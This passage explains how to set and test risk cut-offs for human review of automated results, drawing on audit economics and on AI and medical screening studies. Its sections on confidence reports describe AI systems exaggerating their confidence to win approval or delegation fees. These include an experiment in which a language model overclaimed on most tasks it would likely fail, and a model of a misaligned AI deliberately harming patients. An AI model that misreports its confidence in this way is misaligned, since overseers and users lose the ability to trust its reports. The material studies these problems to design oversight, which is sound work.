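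10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

This is zero when p is 10%. A pure cut-off reviews no low-score queries at all, so every understatement brings the full 10.

Suppose 9,000 of an organisation's 10,000 queries have a risk of 1% and the other 1,000 have a risk of 10%. Reviewing a query is worth −12 in the larger group and +60 in the smaller one. If submitters report risk honestly, a cut-off of 2.5% gains 60,000. Once the submitters of risky queries learn that nobody reviews low scores, they all understate the risk, and the gain falls to zero. Reviewing a random 10% of low-score queries, or slightly more to break the tie between honesty and understatement, restores honest reports. The 900 extra reviews lose 10,800, which leaves a gain of 49,200.

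These random reviews prevent understatement on other queries. Deciding each query alone leaves out that benefit and makes the reviews look like a waste, because each one loses 12 and finds almost nothing.

If understating gains g when it goes unnoticed and loses l when a review exposes it, the share of low scores to review is g/(g + l). A larger penalty therefore makes honesty cheaper to maintain:

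| Submitter's loss if reviewed | Share of low scores to review | Cost of the random reviews | Organisation's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 20% | 21,600 | 38,400 |
| 90 | 10% | 10,800 | 49,200 |
| 190 | 5% | 5,400 | 54,600 |

Reviewers also have to recognise understatements in the cases they review. If they notice only 80% of these, the share has to rise from 10% to 12.5%.

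The organisation must also keep its promise to review. Once everyone reports honestly, it could save 10,800 by stopping the random reviews, but submitters who expect it to stop will understate again. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 queries are risky and the organisation can't commit to the random reviews. In equilibrium, submitters understate 1,400 of the risky queries and the organisation reviews 10% of low scores. One in six low-score queries is then risky, so reviewing them just breaks even. The organisation gains 96,000, all from the 1,600 risky queries that submitters report honestly. It would gain 171,600 if it could commit to the random reviews.

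### Costly verification and random audits

Economists worked out much of this for private claims about income and wealth. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studied agreements between people who can see each other's income only by paying to verify it. Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compared rules for tax audits. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) considered someone trying to extract a payment from a person of unknown wealth, and Mookherjee and Png (1989) extended the analysis to people who dislike risk. In all four papers, the parties can commit to a checking policy in advance, but the other assumptions differ.

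| Model | Penalties | Attitude to risk | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend | Verification reveals the truth, and both sides then honour the agreement | People trade partly to insure themselves | A cut-off, if each claim must bring either certain verification or none |
| Reinganum and Wilde | A fixed tax and a fixed fine | Neutral | A cut-off does at least as well as auditing everyone with the same probability |
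| Border and Sobel | At most everything the person owns | Neutral on both sides | Random audits, less likely for higher reported wealth |
| Mookherjee and Png | Severe enough to make exposure much worse than honesty | The person under audit dislikes risk | Random audits, with a reward for those found honest |

Townsend's cut-off arises because every income report that escapes verification must require the same payment. Otherwise, a borrower would always choose the unverified report with the lowest payment. The contract therefore looks like ordinary debt. If the debt is 50, a borrower who reports an income of at least 50 pays 50, and a lower report triggers verification. Someone with an income of 80 gains nothing by reporting 30, since the lender will check.

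The lender doesn't need to verify every low claim to keep borrowers honest, as long as a liar has more to lose. Suppose the lender can take all 80 from the borrower who falsely claimed to have 30. The borrower saves 20 by lying if the lender doesn't check and loses 30 if the lender does, so checking 40% of such claims is enough to deter the lie. Townsend recognised that random verification could improve on his contract. Random checks don't deter a borrower who has exactly 50 and owes all of it, because the lender has nothing left to take as a penalty. To use random checks, the lender has to leave such borrowers with something they could lose.

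Border and Sobel's scheme does this partly through rebates. For example, a person with wealth of 50 might face a 20% chance of an audit and should pay 30 on average. The collector could charge 30 regardless, or charge 37.5 and return all of it if an audit confirms the report. An honest person who is neutral about risk has no preference between the two. But with the rebate, a richer person who falsely reports wealth of 50 pays 37.5 instead of 30 if not audited, and gets no rebate if audited. Rebates make payments less certain, which leaves people who dislike risk worse off, but Mookherjee and Png found that the best policy still rewards honest people after an audit.

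Reinganum and Wilde's result gives only limited support to cut-offs, because the random policy in their comparison ignores what people report. It therefore audits some people who report high incomes, which nobody would falsely claim. The result does not show that auditing every low report is better than auditing a random share of them.

In tax and debt, people save money by claiming a low income, and a cut-off directs checks to those low claims. With a cut-off on reported risk, by contrast, people who want to avoid review claim low risk, and the rule leaves their reports unchecked. When people can choose their own scores, the audit papers therefore support adding random checks below the risk cut-off.

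### Confidence reports with a price for inaccuracy

An AI system that reports its own confidence may have a similar reason to misreport it, if its training rewards it for getting permission to act. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) models a system that knows its true probability of success, p, and reports a probability r. The system is rewarded by a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average reward when r equals p, and receives a further reward of γ if the overseer approves the action without human review.

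Under the Brier score, which is based on squared error, reporting r when the true probability is p lowers the system's average payoff by β(r − p)², where β is the weight on accuracy. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with a success probability of at least 0.4, and approval adds 0.09 to the system's payoff when β is 1. If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, a system with a true probability between 0.1 and 0.4 will report 0.4, because exaggerating by less than 0.3 lowers its payoff by less than the 0.09 it gains from approval.

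Lovén and Tarkoma solve this by raising the cut-off until a system at the break-even probability would lose exactly as much by reaching it as the prize is worth. Here that cut-off is 0.7, since (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09.

| True probability of success | Cost of claiming 0.7 | Report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.30 | Human review |
| 0.39 | 0.096 | 0.39 | Human review |
| 0.41 | 0.084 | 0.70 | Approval |
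| 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.70 | Approval |
| 0.80 | – | 0.80 | Approval |

The overseer approves exactly the systems it would approve if it could see their true probabilities. Systems between 0.4 and 0.7 all cluster at the bar, as firms cluster below a tax limit, but these systems all deserve approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, provided the prize isn't too large, and that its position doesn't depend on how common each level of ability is.

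A step works because the chance of approval has to change sharply somewhere. If it rises in a straight line with the report, the rule can't separate the two groups perfectly, and any rule that does separate them makes some systems exaggerate. In this example, the chance of approval can rise gradually to certainty at 0.7 instead of jumping, as long as it can rise by about 6.7 percentage points for each percentage point of reported confidence. If it must rise slightly more slowly, the loss is very small, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

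When the prize for approval is very large, the overseer has to approve at random. If the prize is 0.72, no bar is high enough to keep out a system at the break-even point, because even a claim of certainty carries an expected penalty of only 0.36 for that system. The overseer can instead approve claims of certainty half the time, which lowers the expected prize to 0.36 and again separates the systems at 0.4. However, the overseer then gets only half the benefit of perfect approval. This problem never arises under the logarithmic score, because a claim of certainty has an infinite expected penalty for any system that might fail.

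The overseer has to know how much the system values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is really worth 0.16, a bar at 0.7 also lets through systems with true probabilities between 0.3 and 0.4. If it is worth only 0.04, systems between 0.4 and 0.5 have no incentive to report 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this ratio depends on how developers trained the system, which the overseer may not know. They also model only a single encounter with one yes-or-no outcome. A report of 0.7 could mean any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, so it doesn't help someone who needs the actual probability, such as a doctor reading a triage score.

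### Confidence reports backed only by reputation

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) removes the payment for accuracy. An AI agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Before each of two tasks, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports to the user that it is high or that it is low. Some agents always report honestly, and the rest report whatever earns them the most. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how often it meets tasks it can do, and she sees the result only if she delegates.

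Honest reporting by the profit-seeking agents is never an equilibrium when the report matters. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. Agents would then lose nothing by making false reports, so they would start making them.

In the last round, with no future fees to protect, every profit-seeking agent claims high confidence. The claim can still inform the user because honest agents make it only when it is true. Suppose 40% of tasks are easy, and the chance of success is 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. The user delegates only if the chance of success is at least 60%. If half of all agents are honest, a claim of high confidence implies a 64% chance of success, so the user delegates. If a third are honest, it implies exactly 60%. With fewer honest agents, the user ignores every report and does all the work herself.

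In the first round, the agent also considers its reputation. If its reputation would survive a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. If one failure would end the user's trust, a false claim earns a fee now but has a 70% chance of failing and losing the next fee. The agent exaggerates on every hard task only if the current fee is worth more to it than 70% of the next one. A more patient agent exaggerates on some hard tasks, and does so more often when the user trusts it more, because she is more willing to forgive a failure.

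Agents can also under-report, but only when the user thinks fewer than half of them are honest. A low report can then be at least as good a sign as a high one.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. It exaggerated 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts it always would, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

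The model also answered real mathematics questions without being told the odds. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Among answers stated with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it. A 90% cut-off chosen from the direct answers would therefore have let through errors at twice the expected rate once the model's reported confidence determined whether it got the work.

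Arghal and colleagues use the reporting pattern from the first experiment to calculate that a user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68% of what she would gain by delegating to an honest agent. Understanding the agent's incentives would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports leave out the information needed to recover the rest. The experiment tested one model with a prompt that described these incentives, so it is not evidence that systems in ordinary use behave the same way.

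### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

In both models of confidence reports, any agent that misreports does so for a known reward, either approval or a fee. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), a designer delegates decisions to an AI whose aims may match the designer's or directly oppose them. The running example is a medical treatment that scores +1 for each patient it helps, −1 for each it harms, and 0 for each left untreated. The designer knows what share of each patient group would benefit. They can fix the share of each group to be treated and let the AI choose the patients, and they can limit how much the AI's data reveal about individuals.

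In a group where 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment, a well-aligned AI with unrestricted data and a treatment rate of 4/9 chooses exactly those patients, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI with the same data and treatment rate chooses only patients who wouldn't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 gets a weighted payoff of −1/9 and would do better to treat nobody.

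Now suppose the designer restricts the data so that no one can use them to identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and lowers the treatment rate to 1/6. The payoff is 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst, where a third of those treated still benefit. The weighted total is +1/36, so limited delegation becomes worthwhile. Fixing treatment rates alone can't achieve this, because every gain in the best case then brings an equal loss in the worst.

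Fudenberg and Liang prove that the designer should delegate only in groups whose rate of benefit is within a cut-off distance of one half, where treating everyone and treating nobody are equally good. If the rates in three groups are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a designer who becomes more cautious stops delegating first in the 1/10 group, then in the 7/10 group and last in the 4/9 group. In the 1/10 group, no restriction on data can guarantee treated patients more than a 10% chance of benefiting, so the worst case can be −0.8 for each of them. In the 4/9 group, the tightest restriction limits the worst case to −1/9.

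This cut-off is safe from manipulation because it uses past rates for whole groups, which the AI can't alter. Asking the AI for each patient's probability and treating everyone above one half is never better than fixing the rate, and it can be worse. In the 4/9 group with unrestricted data, a misaligned AI could report probabilities that lead the designer to treat the 5/9 of patients who don't benefit, while a fixed rate would limit treatment to 4/9 of the group.

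An organisation could apply the same idea by fixing the share of each type of query that may skip review and letting software choose only which queries make up that share. The theory deliberately assumes the worst case, in which a misaligned AI knows everything about the patients and always does the most harm it can. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems and learning about alignment over time to future work.

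### Reviewers who choose how hard to check

Even a reviewer who isn't tired may decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and who decides how much effort to spend checking the AI's result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the organisation, which also bears 30% of the worker's costs.

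Suppose doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 2 and using the AI has no direct effect on it. Handing the task over unchecked saves the worker 2 but loses 1.4 through the lower success rate, a net gain of 0.6. The organisation saves 0.6 but loses 2.6, a net loss of 2. If doing the task by hand lowered the worker's payoff by only 1.3, a worker who is poor at checking would do it by hand every time. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best choice is normally to hand over all of them or none. Two workers with almost the same ability can therefore behave very differently.

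A better AI can make the outcome worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker with a cost of 1.3 hands all of these tasks to it, and the success rate on them falls from 75% to 70%. Checking also becomes less rewarding because there are fewer errors to find.

By the same reasoning, reviewers have a private cut-off on risk. Suppose a worker with a cost of 2 is fairly good at reviewing AI results, with a checking ability of 1 on the paper's measure. Under the paper's formula for detecting errors, the first unit of effort costs 1 and brings an expected benefit of 17 times the risk, so checking is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5.9%. If the organisation sends this worker everything above 2.5%, the worker will approve the results between 2.5% and 5.9% without checking them. Single crossing still holds, but the organisation's best cut-off is now at least 5.9%, unless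 it changes the worker's incentives. A payment that covers half the cost of checking would lower the private cut-off to 2.9%.

In Huang and colleagues' model, rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check, although the effect depends on the workers' ability. They illustrate the model with data on a clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician's diagnoses fully matched those of experts in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone matched in 36.8%. Seeing the AI's output cut the time per case by about a third. If the model is right, the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. The data come from one person and a small sample, and Huang and colleagues present them as an illustration, not a test.

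Rewards for visible behaviour can also discourage good decisions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 people, hired through an online job platform, categorised images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped determine who would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI. Making these changes visible reduced them from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose changes were visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

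An organisation that judges reviewers by how often they overrule the machine could have a similar problem, because reviewers might change correct results to look independent. Telling reviewers that only accuracy counts may not be enough to prevent this. The workers in Almog's study knew that the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy. Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other and tied their pay to their partner's accuracy. They still penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

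## Setting and testing a cut-off with data

An organisation can test whether a cut-off suits its queries by measuring the value of review at every score. Its ordinary records are not enough, because its current cut-off determines which errors anyone finds.

### Errors below the line

For example, an organisation might review the riskiest 1,000 of its 10,000 daily queries and correct 150 errors. If the other 9,000 queries have an average risk of 1%, another 90 errors get through. Leaving aside errors the reviewers overlooked, they have found 63% of all errors. If the average risk is 3%, another 270 errors get through and the reviewers have found only 36%. The organisation's records look the same in both cases because they include only the errors that reviewers found. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

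Retraining the scoring model can make the problem worse if the organisation treats unreviewed results as correct, because the model then learns to keep giving low scores to queries like those that went unreviewed. Complaints reveal some of the hidden errors, but customers are more likely to report an overcharge than an undercharge.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examines breast-screening software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. An older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. Testing a cut-off of 10 on detected cancers alone would therefore overstate both the share of cancers it includes and the newer version's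 advantage.

Some interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are not yet visible at the earlier screening, so no reader could have found them. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. AI software scored each mammogram, and two radiologists judged whether it had shown nothing, minimal signs or a cancer that the original readers had missed. An organisation can do the same with any error discovered later, by looking up the case's risk score and asking whether a reviewer could have caught the error.

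Waiting for errors to surface is slower and less reliable than checking a random sample. If reviewers check a random 2% of the 9,000 low-score queries, each error they find represents about 50. Three errors in a day's 180 reviews would mean an estimated 150 among all 9,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 430, so the organisation needs several weeks of reviews to narrow that range. The selection has to be random because reviewers who pick out suspicious results will find more errors than are typical at that score. These reviews can also deter people from understating risk.

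### Estimating the value of review

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Divide the scores into bands, with narrower bands near the expected break-even point. A wide band can hide a change of sign, because only its average is visible.
2. Draw a random sample of queries from every band, and save the machine's results before anyone reviews them.
3. Have the usual reviewers check the sample with the usual time and tools, without knowing which queries belong to the test.
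4. Have experts decide which of the reviewers' changes were right.
5. Calculate the average value of review in each band.

The fourth step needs fewer expert judgements than one might expect. A result that the reviewer leaves unchanged causes the same loss with or without the review, so experts only have to look at results that the reviewer changed. If reviewers fix f wrong results and spoil g correct ones in a sample of n, the estimated value of review is

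L(f − g)/n − c

This formula doesn't need separate estimates of the risk, the catch rate and the spoiling rate. Errors that reviewers miss don't count towards f. If reviewers change 4% of results, a sample of 1,000 needs about 40 expert judgements. An organisation that is also considering blocking results needs to know the risk, so its experts have to check a sample of the unchanged results too.

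### How many reviews a band needs

For a band with risk p, the usual formula for the number of reviews that gives a margin of error e at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With a risk of 2.5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 940 reviews, so ten such bands need about 9,400. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number of reviews to about 3,750 per band. The formula assumes that experts establish whether each sampled result is right, including those the reviewers left unchanged.

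At the usual costs, with a catch rate of 0.8 and no spoiling, 940 reviews near the break-even point are enough to estimate the value of review to within about 9. A spoiling rate of 2% widens this margin to about 13, because fixed and spoiled results both add random variation even when they cancel out on average. Bands far from the break-even point need fewer reviews, since we only need to know whether the value is positive or negative.

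Low-risk bands allow a quicker test. Lonkar shows that if a sample of n results contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is never zero. It takes 119 results without an error to show that the risk is below 2.5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the true risk is 1%, there is only a 30% chance that 119 results contain no errors, so the smaller sample often fails to show that the risk is below 2.5%.

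All these numbers hold only if errors are independent. Lonkar warns that errors may not be independent across pages from one bank statement, or across invoices based on one supplier's template. In the extreme case, where a supplier's invoices are either all right or all wrong, 940 invoices from 94 suppliers provide only as much information as 94 independent ones.

### Sign changes and held-out data

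The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 reviews in each band, with the usual costs. The last column gives the estimates from a second sample of the same size.

| Score band | Share of queries | Errors fixed | Results spoiled | Value of review, with 95% margin | Value in second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 3 | −15 ± 6 | −14 |
| 2 | 25% | 29 | 4 | +5 ± 11 | +3 |
| 3 | 15% | 21 | 6 | −5 ± 10 | +4 |
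| 4 | 8% | 72 | 8 | +44 ± 17 | +41 |
| 5 | 2% | 210 | 15 | +175 ± 27 | +181 |

Evidence against a cut-off requires a band where the value of review is clearly positive and a higher band where it is clearly negative. In the first sample, the value changes sign three times as the score rises, while single crossing allows only one change, from negative to positive. But the values in bands 2 and 3 are too close to zero for their signs to be reliable.

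Counting the signs of uncertain estimates produces many false alarms. Suppose four neighbouring bands all have a true value of zero, so each estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative. Only 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns are consistent with a cut-off, so the chance of an apparent violation is 69%.

The number of sign changes also doesn't measure how much a cut-off loses. To measure that loss, the organisation has to compare the best cut-off with the best unrestricted rule, which can review any combination of bands. In the first sample, the best unrestricted rule reviews bands 2, 4 and 5 and gains 8.27 per query, averaged over all queries. The best cut-off reviews band 2 and everything above it, and gains 7.52. This comparison favours the unrestricted rule. Five bands allow 32 rules, including six cut-offs, so the best of the 32 can never do worse than the best cut-off on the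 data used to choose them.

The second sample was not used to choose the rules, so it gives a fair comparison. On this sample, the cut-off gains 8.25 and the unrestricted rule gains 7.65. The apparent advantage of skipping band 3 was probably due to chance.

The two rules differ only in how they treat band 3, so the comparison depends on that band. Its value has a margin of error of 10, and it makes up 15% of queries, so the margin on the comparison is 1.5 per query. This is larger than the difference between the rules in either sample. Any further reviews should therefore go to band 3. With 10,000 reviews there, the margin on its value would fall to about 3.

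The organisation can test the rule on the second sample only once. If it adjusts the rule after seeing the results, it needs new data for the next test.

### Falling error rates are a different condition

Many evaluations check whether the error rate among accepted results falls as the system accepts fewer of them. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a confidence score a *monotone routing signal* if the success rate among accepted results never falls as the required confidence rises. For a risk score, this means that the error rate among accepted results never rises as the cut-off is lowered. This condition neither implies single crossing nor follows from it, though the two sound alike.

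| Score | Queries | Risk | Error rate if this score and all lower ones are accepted | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1% | 1.0% | −12 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4% | 1.4% | +12 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2% | 1.6% | −4 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 20% | 3.4% | +140 |

Each stricter cut-off lowers the error rate among accepted results, from 3.4% to 1.6%, 1.4% and 1.0%, so the score is a monotone routing signal. But the value of review changes sign three times as the score rises, and the best policy reviews scores 2 and 4 and skips score 3. The many safe queries at score 1 keep the average error rate low, which hides the fact that scores 2 and 3 are out of order. The best cut-off gains 144,000, compared with 152,000 for the best policy.

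Single crossing can also hold when the error rate among accepted cases does not fall steadily as the cut-off is lowered. Suppose three equally common scores, from lowest to highest, have risks of 2%, 1% and 10%, and only the highest score justifies a review. A cut-off is then optimal, but accepting only the lowest score gives an error rate of 2%, while accepting the lowest two gives 1.5%.

Even when risk rises at every step, the error rate among accepted results does not measure what reviewers achieve, because it would fall just as steadily if they corrected nothing. A test of single crossing therefore has to measure the results of review as well as the machine's errors.

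### The READY test of AI agents

Chatrath and colleagues developed READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a procedure for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs. They tried it on 16 agent systems that audited patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a person.

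The researchers divided 750 cases at random into two halves. On the first half, they chose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews to reach a target success rate plus a margin of five percentage points. They then fixed the threshold and applied it to the second half. A system passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate, including reviewed cases, reached the target. These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

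| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Success rate with review | Lower bound | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter fewer reviews because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from. The results also show why held-out data matter. Across all systems and 31 targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed, but only 46% would have without the five-point margin.

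No person reviewed any of the answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, however hard the case, and then repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Average share of cases reviewed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

With reviewers at 80% accuracy, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to review, so uncertainty about the reviewers can matter more than the difference between two agents. The test also assumes that reviewers do equally well on every case, which means review helps most where the agent is most likely to be wrong. It therefore can't show whether reviewers fail on the same cases as the agent, although Chatrath and colleagues note that cases sent to review may be harder than average.

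They compared the cut-off with a rule that sends every "indeterminate" answer to review and applies a confidence threshold to the rest. This rule needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviews. Indeterminate answers were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite answers.

The agents' average confidence was 89.4% for "yes" answers and 89.1% for "no" answers, but 85.6% of the "yes" answers were right and only 65.7% of the "no" answers were. At similar confidence, a "no" was much more likely to need correction, and a separate threshold for each type of answer could take account of this. Chatrath and colleagues argue that a single threshold loses no information, because confidence still predicts success within each type, but that doesn't follow when the two types differ this much in accuracy at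 similar confidence.

### What a finite-sample guarantee covers

READY tests a threshold after someone has chosen it. Other methods choose the threshold in a way that limits the error rate in advance, for any sample size. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start with an existing policy and a fallback, such as a more careful model. They want to change as few decisions as possible while keeping the probability of a *violation*, a loss at or above a set size, within a limit. They prove that the best policy switches to the fallback where switching reduces the probability of a violation the most. Their cut-off therefore applies to the benefit of switching, as in the argument for ranking queries by value.

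The method estimates this benefit for each case and then uses n other cases with known outcomes to set the cut-off. For each possible cut-off, it counts the violations that would have occurred, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It chooses the highest cut-off that keeps the result within the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 5%, this allows 49 violations. With the same limit and fewer than 19 cases, no cut-off qualifies even if there are no violations.

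The strongest guarantee requires that the fallback never causes a violation and that the past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This rules out a gradual change in the queries. If both conditions hold, the expected rate of violations stays within the limit even with a poor score, which only makes the method switch to the fallback more often than necessary.

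"Expected" means averaged over all the samples the organisation might have drawn. With 999 cases, a finely graded score and an existing policy that exceeds the limit, the true rate after any one calibration typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and it is above 5% almost half the time. An organisation that wants 95% confidence in its own cut-off needs a stricter test, such as READY's lower bound.

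Blocking a result may count as a fallback that never fails, but human review rarely counts as one. A fallback that can fail may turn correct results into errors, so using it more often can raise the error rate. For this situation, Joshi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that the expected error rate exceeds the limit by at most a constant times log(n)/n, where n is the number of cases. Going from 1,000 cases to 10,000 shrinks this bound by a factor of about 7.5, but the constant depends on the distribution of the data, which the organisation doesn't know.

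The weaker guarantee also needs more assumptions. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and the fallback alone must meet the limit while the original policy exceeds it. On average, switching must reduce violations at every positive score, by an amount that doesn't vanish too quickly near zero. This last assumption fails if reviewers do more harm than good over some range of scores. The method therefore helps choose the level of a cut-off, but it assumes much of what a test of single crossing would check.

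In one experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions and could send them to a larger model, which was wrong 23.4% of the time. To keep errors at 30%, the method sent 48% of questions to the larger model, while choosing questions at random required sending 63%. This shows that the score contains useful information, but not that a cut-off is better than other rules based on the same score. Joshi and colleagues also don't claim that their assumptions hold in this experiment.

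### MASAI and the second reader

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a rule based on an AI score from 1 to 10. Under that rule, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results of a trial of AI-supported mammography screening in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and the analysis left out 19 of them (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

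| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last two rows come from the medical reference service epocrates. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new approach was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

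The trial also shows that studying a rare outcome requires many cases. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. Even with that many women, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

MASAI is good evidence that a programme can use a risk score to reduce the number of second readings without missing more cancers. It is weaker evidence about the cut-off, because the software also gave radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. No woman in the AI group had more readers than women in the other group, so extra readings can't explain the higher detection rate.

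The trial did not compare different cut-offs or other kinds of rule. A second reader might find few extra cancers at a score of 10, if the first reader already sees most of them, and more at a score of 8, where the signs are fainter. To test this, a trial would have to randomly assign cases at each score to one or two readers.

### CoDoC and a region with two ends

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues present CoDoC, a system that either accepts an AI's reading of a medical image or defers to clinicians. CoDoC learns from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are all available. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, and it defers when the clinicians are.

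The AI's score runs from confidence that the patient is healthy to confidence that the patient has the disease, so CoDoC defers to clinicians between a lower and an upper cut-off, as Chow's rule does with class probability. Unlike Chow's rule, CoDoC also takes the clinicians' accuracy into account.

On past mammograms from Britain, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested, without missing more cases.

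The study supports measuring the clinicians' advantage at each score before choosing the shape of the rule. The two-ended region is compatible with cut-offs on value, since CoDoC applies a cut-off to the estimated advantage. The study used clinicians' past decisions on a normal mix of images, and their accuracy might change if they saw only the doubtful ones.

### A score that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a score that an American hospital used to select patients for an extra-care programme. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

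The score predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

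In both groups, patients with higher scores had more chronic conditions on average, so a cut-off within either group would have selected sicker patients. The errors came from scoring both groups on one scale that measured the wrong outcome. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the measured bias fell by 84%. The hospital could have applied a cut-off to the new score in the same way.

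Testing the original score against costs would not have revealed the problem, because the score predicted costs well. A test of human review could miss errors in the same way if the organisation counted only those that led to a refund and some customers rarely complained. The study also does not establish the best rule for selecting patients, because it measured how ill they were rather than how much the programme helped them, and the sickest patients may not benefit most.
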